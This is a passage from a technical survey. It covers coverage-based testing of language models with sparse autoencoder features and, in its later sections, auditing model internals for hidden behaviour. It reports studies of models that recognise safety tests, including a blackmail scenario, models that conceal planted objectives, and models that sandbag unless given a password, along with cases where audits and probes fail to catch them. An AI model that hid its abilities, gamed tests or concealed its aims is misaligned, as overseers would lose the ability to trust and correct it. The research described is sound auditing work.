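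The class-balance experiment compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from that class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. On Llama 2, boundary coverage was 31.3% for the 2,500 texts, 32.7% for the 5,000 from the same class, and 45.0% for the 5,000 from two classes. A tester with labelled data can count the classes, so the result is useful mainly for choosing which unlabelled texts to label.

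### Guiding text generation by coverage

Ren and colleagues also built a fuzzer for text. Starting from 1,000 seeds, it replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words, and put an altered text back in the pool if it raised coverage. The table compares the fuzzer with random changes, using 10,000 generated texts for each method.

| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 classification tests | Fall in BLEU on generated text |
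|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | 7.11% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 7.56% |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 7.94% |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 7.61% |
| All three together | 2,045 | 10.65% |

Using a single criterion raised the failure rate by between 0.15 and 2.26 percentage points. Keeping a text if it increased coverage under any of the three raised the rate by 4.56 points, from 15.89% to 20.45%. Computing the three criteria added about four minutes for the classification tasks and more than two hours for translation and summarisation.

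Coverage may not account for all of this gain. The guided fuzzer could alter the same text repeatedly, while the random baseline, as Ren and colleagues describe it, changed only the original texts. Testing a fuzzer that returned a random share of its texts to the pool for further changes would show how much of the gain comes from repeated changes. These changes can also alter a text's meaning, and the researchers do not report asking people whether the original labels still applied. They also counted failures rather than the faults that caused them.

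### Sparse autoencoder features as units

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that describes a layer's activations using many directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers train it on activations recorded from the language model and hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable pattern. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use this version:

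z = ReLU(xW)

x̂ = zWᵀ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|z|

Here x is the list of activations for a token, z is the much longer list of feature activations, and x̂ is the approximation of x rebuilt from z. The columns of W are the feature directions. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂, while the penalty, weighted by λ, pushes most feature activations to zero.

In the two-neuron example, the columns of W would be A, B and C. If a text contains only pattern A at strength 2, the neurons' activations are (2, 0). Multiplying these by the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU leaves only A active, so the rebuilt activations are also (2, 0). If A and B occur together at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), both features come out at 0.5, and the rebuilt activations are half their correct values. The method works best when few patterns occur at once.

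A common alternative to the penalty is to keep a fixed number of features per token. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a collection of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, keeps the 50 or 100 strongest. For a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, each layer's autoencoder has about 64,000 features. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask another language model to describe what the passages have in common.

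Feature coverage is the share of features, rather than neurons, that at least one test activates. It has two practical advantages over neuron coverage. A single token activates at most 100 of 64,000 features, about 0.16%, so the score does not reach 100% after a few texts. Testers can also use an uncovered feature's description to decide what kind of text to write, which they can't do with an idle neuron's number.

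### Writing texts for missing features

Li and colleagues turned this idea into a method for generating data. They start with a dataset and a large reference collection of texts from the same field, and define feature activation coverage as

FAC = |F(Q)| / |F(P)|

F(P) is the set of task-relevant features that at least one reference text activates, and F(Q) is the corresponding set for the dataset. If the reference texts activate 200 such features and the dataset activates 150 of them, coverage is 75% and 50 features are missing. A feature counts as active if its activation on any token exceeds a threshold δ, so one word can be enough to activate it, unlike with Ren and colleagues' averages.

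A language model, GPT-4o mini, selects the relevant features based on the ten passages that activate each one most strongly. For a detector of toxic requests, it kept a feature that responded to questions about robbery and burglary and rejected one that responded to the word "According".

For each missing feature, the method then does the following:

1. Ask a language model to write a few texts that fit the feature's description.
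2. Run these texts through the tested model and its autoencoder, and pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
3. Show the language model both texts as examples and ask for more.
4. Keep the new texts that activate the feature above the threshold, strongest first.

Steps 2 and 4 need white-box access, but the method uses no gradients. Giving the language model a strong and a weak example led to higher coverage than giving it the description alone.

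Li and colleagues trained models on the resulting texts and compared them with models trained on data from seven other generation methods. On toxicity detection, the baseline scored 39.0%, the best rival 58.8% and their method 62.6% on a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100%. On judging which of two answers is better, accuracy was 62.9% for the baseline, 72.8% for the best rival and 76.2% for their method. In a test of following instructions, GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and preferred the models' answers to its own in 1.8%, 11.1% and 21.3% of cases, in the same order.

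The study also separated the effect of coverage from that of the amount of data, which few studies of neuron coverage have done. With the total fixed at 200 texts, covering 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the missing features improved toxicity detection at every step. Coverage and the toxicity score had a correlation of 0.95 across the generation methods. Texts based on Llama's features also improved models from two other families, Mistral and Qwen, so a tester who can't read one model's activations might be able to use another's.

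Toxicity detection improved as the threshold δ rose from 1 to 2, probably because weak activations are often noise. At 4, too few features remained on the list and performance fell. The researchers used features from only one layer, which they suggest is not enough for complex reasoning because it may depend on several layers. Their preliminary results on mathematics and programming are consistent with this.

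### What testing would require

Li and colleagues built the method to make training data and measured its success by how much models improved after training. A tester would instead give the texts to the unchanged model and look for wrong answers, so each text would need an oracle. For a request to help with a burglary, a simple rule may be enough, such as requiring the model to refuse. For most questions, someone would have to supply or check the answer.

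The reference texts would also have to represent the model's actual use, because the method lists only features that they activate and can't discover a condition that they lack. Filtering the features for relevance creates a similar gap. In *DeepXplore*'s clown example, someone choosing features for a face detector might well discard "red" as irrelevant, yet the error depends on it. The list also contains only single features, so it would miss combinations, as neuron coverage does.

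The autoencoder can show that a text activates a feature, but people would have to judge whether a user might write that text. Testers would also need to compare the method with the same language model without the list of missing features. Li and colleagues' results do not settle whether the list would help find errors, because data that is better for training may not be better at exposing errors.

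### Gaps in existing benchmarks

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) measured the feature coverage of ten benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, by running them through Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Together, the ten left 314 features essentially untested, including one for an assistant explaining why it needs more information and one for regulatory compliance. Nine of the ten missed at least 30% of the features. Much of this is harmless, since a mathematics test has no reason to cover sports news. When a language model judged which features were relevant to each benchmark, the share missed was between 4.9% and 34.5%.

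Their method also estimates how well the model does on each feature:

score = Σ mᵢ · sᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here mᵢ is the model's mark on question i, from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is the feature's average activation on that question. If a feature activates at 0.8 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one it gets right, its score is 0.2. Some of the lowest scores belonged to features for politely declining a request. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove the model is weak in that area, because the feature may simply be active on the hardest questions.

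*Qwen-Scope* uses coverage to find redundant benchmarks. If a few questions activate most of the features that the whole benchmark activates, the rest add little. Across 17 benchmarks, a redundancy score based on this idea had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how well small subsets preserved the ranking of 26 versions of a model, a direct measure of redundancy. The competition problems in MATH activated 63% of the features that the school-level problems in GSM8K activated, while GSM8K activated only 10% of MATH's. These figures count only the features active on the last token of each question, so they miss anything the model represents only earlier in the text.

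### Limits of features as units

An autoencoder's dictionary, the list of features it has learned, can leave out concepts that the model uses, especially rare ones, because the training data contain few examples of them. Bohacek and colleagues point out that their method cannot detect gaps outside the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) add that an inactive feature does not mean that the information is absent. An autoencoder may split one concept among several features. A specialised feature may also absorb part of a broader one. For example, an animal feature may not activate on "dog" because a separate dog feature activates instead, so a tester would see a gap in coverage of animals that doesn't exist.

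Features can also respond to unrelated patterns, which is the problem they were meant to solve. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) shows one feature that activated on phrases about a legal breach, Gaelic festivals, the chancel of a church and spectroscopic coverage. A test about festivals would count as covering all four. A convincing description of a feature does not rule this out. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which automatic interpretability scores were similar for features from trained and untrained language models.

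Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3, changing only the random starting weights, and found that the runs shared only 30% of their features. Coverage scores of 70% from two runs may therefore refer to largely different features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the training 96 times on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features per run. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. The smaller dictionary may explain part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's figure.

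Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. Together, however, they filled much the same region of the activation space in every run, as if each run had divided that region into features differently. A tester could therefore restrict coverage to features that reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and kept the most stable, which gave them a dictionary that reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

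Making a single run stable is harder. One proposal, archetypal autoencoders, builds each feature direction from a set of data points. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes its apparent stability to starting both runs from the same cluster centres. *Aligned Training* (2026) changes the training method and reports better agreement between runs on a Gemma model with 65,000 features.

Rarely active features are the hardest to handle. A feature that no test activates may be rare, or it may be dead, meaning that no input activates it. *Qwen-Scope*'s training method leaves almost no dead features, but rare ones take a lot of text to find. If a feature activates on one token in a million, a tester needs about three million tokens, or about 23,000 texts of 128 tokens, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Joshi and colleagues excluded every feature that fewer than 20 of their 200 reference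 texts activated, because estimates from so few examples are unreliable. A tester who did the same would get a steadier score but would stop looking for the unusual conditions that ordinary test sets already miss.

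## Examining a language model's internals for behaviour its outputs do not show

Developers mostly test a language model by sending it prompts and judging its replies. An auditor, someone who examines a model for faults or undesirable behaviour, may also read or change its activations. Auditors use features and other internal tools to predict how the model will behave in conditions the test prompts do not cover.

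### Why test conversations can mislead

Test conversations only partly resemble real use. A tester may invent a company and a handful of emails, while a real user brings years of files and half-finished work. If a model's behaviour depends on such differences, good replies in testing are weak evidence about its replies in use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed. Srivastava's lower bounds concern the same danger, hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger and that tests rarely reach.

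A likely example of behaviour that outputs do not show comes from an Anthropic safety test of its model Claude Opus 4.6. In the test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle will retire it and that he is having an affair, and the testers check whether it will blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated its activations into text and found the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

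Their translator consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the activation accurately. The rebuilt activations scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a historical source that the text never mentioned, so a single phrase from one is weak evidence.

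Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore translated the activations at 50 random points in each of many conversations, and counted a conversation as "aware" if any translation referred to a test. This happened more often in tests than in real use, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Among 50 real conversations with Anthropic's coding tool, they counted two as aware, both about designing tests. These results suggest that the translations pick up signs that the model recognises tests, but they do not show that it would have blackmailed Kyle if it had taken the scenario to be real.

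### Training a probe on activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, trace its popularity to studies from the mid-2010s, which asked whether a layer's activations contained such things as word classes or sentence length. An auditor who wants to detect deception could build a probe as follows:

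1. Collect answers that are known to be honest or deceptive.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations, a, in one layer.
3. Find weights w and a constant b for which w · a + b is positive for the deceptive answers and negative for the honest ones, as far as possible.
4. Check the probe on labelled answers left out of step 3, then apply it to new ones.

A simple choice for w is the difference between the two averages. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activations of (3, 1) for deceptive answers and (1, 2) for honest ones. Then w = (2, −1), and setting b = −2.5 puts the dividing line halfway between the averages. A new answer with activations (2.5, 1) scores 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the probe flags it as deceptive. An answer with activations (1.5, 2) scores −1.5, so the probe does not flag it.

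The auditor has to decide in advance what to look for, and the probe may instead learn something that often occurs with it. If most of the deceptive examples are about money, the probe may flag honest answers about money. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues urge caution in interpreting such results.

### Searching by feature

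Auditors who don't know what to look for can start with sparse autoencoder features. In *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an auditing program a tool that does this. The tool runs the model on 50 general prompts and lists the 50 strongest features at each token. It then discards the tokens whose features have no common theme, since these are probably noise. The auditing program reads the descriptions of the remaining features, forms a guess and questions the model about it.

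One model had a planted tendency to be sceptical about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. With ordinary chat alone, the auditing program identified this in one of 16 attempts. With the feature tool, it found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in eight of 16. Two tools that use only outputs succeeded in 15 of 16, so the features helped here but were not necessary.

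An audit can also find a relevant feature and still miss the behaviour. Another model wrote programs that passed a test by containing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The tool found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditing program asked the model only general questions about puzzles and code.

### Changing an activation

Probes and features show what accompanies a behaviour. To test whether an internal pattern causes it, researchers change the activations while the model is running and compare the replies. This method is known as steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the formula

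h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · d / ‖d‖

where h is the original activation, d is the direction of the change, the double bars give a vector's length, and α sets the strength. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. With d = (0, 2) and α = 0.4, the change has length 2 and the new activation is (3, 6).

In one experiment, a hidden instruction contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers translated the model's activation at the end of the formula into text, replaced "reward" with "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activation at that point alone, which produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the result is good evidence that the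 model's internal record of the reward influenced its answer.

Steering is less reliable in other cases. When the researchers tried to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", they succeeded only about half the time. Steering can also produce behaviour that the unaltered model does not have. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which gave the auditing program false leads.

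### Audits with planted behaviours

Nobody has a list of a real model's hidden behaviours to check an audit against. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the aim. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues add in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that teams found it by inspecting sparse autoencoder features, one of several techniques in the study.

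The study involved only one model and four teams, so it could show that such an audit is possible but not how often audits succeed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had automated auditors examine the same model. Auditors that could read translated activations found the root cause of its behaviour more effectively than those that could not, even without access to its training data.

A larger exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), had a much worse outcome. It tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. A "red team" of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations prepared five versions of a model with 70 billion weights. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. A "blue team" of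 similar size had to tell them apart, and could compare them with a weaker model that it knew to be harmless.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models further, and it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average.

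The red team had made the underperformance look like ordinary weakness and had given some models odd but harmless habits that looked suspicious. Methods based on outputs alone therefore failed. The probes did better, correctly flagging one of the underperforming models on many tests, but the harmless habits also triggered them, so the blue team could not tell which probe results to trust.

Further training was the most effective method, and training on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. This sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues note that one blue team and ten models, counting those in a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

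### Output-only and internal tools compared

*AuditBench* uses many more models and replaces human teams with a program, so researchers can repeat an audit with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An auditing program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

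With ordinary chat, the program found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text rather than as a chat. Two similar output-only tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than chat (34.5% to 35.0%). The gain therefore came from trying many different inputs, as a fuzzer does. But a public chat service may not let users make the model continue plain text, so an outside auditor may not be able to use the best of these tools.

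The internal tools were less effective. On the easiest models to audit, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models, and steering towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

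These rates depend on how well one program uses the tools as well as on how much information the tools provide. The program often ignored useful evidence or followed misleading evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger programs to depend less on how a tool presents its results. The output-only tools also had an advantage on models trained on documents, because a model continuing plain text can reproduce material similar to those documents. The best tool's success rate on these models was above 80%.

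In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out that an internal tool may appear useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. To control for this, they trained 720 small models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a planted rule that depended on one to four of the ten. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one. An auditing program received ten inputs with a model's answers and had to predict the model's answers to other inputs. The table gives the share of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points.

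| Extra information for the auditing program | Models with true explanations | Models with no explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradient-based relevance scores | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the relevance scores helped by four or five points, and features did not help. With only three example answers instead of ten, the relevance scores' advantage over no extra information grew to about ten points.

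Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. A gradient measures how strongly a piece of information affects the answer. Features mostly reflect which information is present, and the model reads all ten pieces whether or not its rule uses them. When the researchers tested how well each tool's scores separated the information in the rule from the rest, the gradient methods scored above 0.79 and the features about 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

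Another approach is to train the model to describe itself. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*) add a small set of trainable weights that makes a model state its planted behaviour in plain language. Their method detected all seven behaviours they tried, while an earlier method of the same kind missed some and reported wrong behaviours instead. The method needs both the model and the data used to plant the behaviour, so it suits a developer checking its own training better than an outside auditor.

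### The case for deeper access

Researchers disagree about how much of a model outside auditors should be able to examine. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had relied on queries alone. They argue that this is not enough, because a language model has far too many possible inputs to try, so queries that find no failure do not show that there is none. Developers who know the tests can also train a model to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw.

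An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to find failures that query-only searches miss, as AutoAttack did on image classifiers. The auditor can also train the model further to check for harmful abilities that earlier training suppressed but did not remove. This check matters if users will be able to train the model too, either through the developer's service or because the weights are public.

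Casper and colleagues also expect internal evidence to support stronger conclusions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Conversations can provide only examples of its behaviour. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt. But a classifier may fail because it is too simple or reads the wrong layer, so the auditor would need to rule out both causes.

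The same paper argues for access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which it calls "outside-the-box" access. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can concentrate on what remains untested. The paper also warns that a weak audit may be worse than none if it leads the public to trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as a minimum for auditors, not a limit. It argues that queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself, work with any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It also claims that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is doubtful for a model that distinguishes tests from real use. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than queries.

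### Objections to deeper access

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model's weights, which would expose trade secrets and let others misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. Auditors could run their tools through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They could work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Or the law could require them to keep information confidential and remain independent, as it does for financial auditors.

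Each safeguard has difficulties. On-site rooms are expensive. An interface can reveal weights indirectly, since someone who sees an activation of 2 and its weighted value of 0.6 can work out that the weight is 0.3. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the problem of designing an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit. Their proposals weaken the security objection, but nobody could adopt all of them immediately.

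Critics can also argue that deeper access is of little use while the tools for reading a model's internals are so weak. The results from *AuditBench* and *Pando* support this for sparse autoencoder features, but not for all uses of the weights. Gradients helped in *Pando* and further training was the best method in the sandbagging exercise, and both require more than queries. An auditor with the weights can still use every output-only tool, so the comparisons are a better guide to how auditors should spend their time than to how much access they should have.

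A third difficulty is that nearly all the successes of internal tools come from planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An auditing program then had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour.

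Access to activations did not improve these predictions over reading the conversation alone, whichever of three companies' models made them. The researchers tried sparse autoencoder features, translated activations, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. They suggest that planting a behaviour through training leaves ideas in the activations that are missing from the prompt, such as a secret word, and an auditor can look for these. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is often an ordinary part of the prompt. The translations usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

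Karvonen and colleagues did not let their auditing program change activations, because that would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. Their test also covers only behaviour that a prompt edit can explain, so it is weaker evidence about cases that no edit can settle, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily internal tools find it. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched the models on how often they showed the quirks. Four internal tools still varied greatly in how well they worked, depending on the training method. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural behaviour would arise, often made it harder to find. So did training a new model on the replies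 of one that already had the quirk.

A planted behaviour can also be harder to find than one that arises naturally. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that underperformed as a result of its own reasoning might leave some of that reasoning in writing for an auditor to read, although it might also resist the audit more actively.
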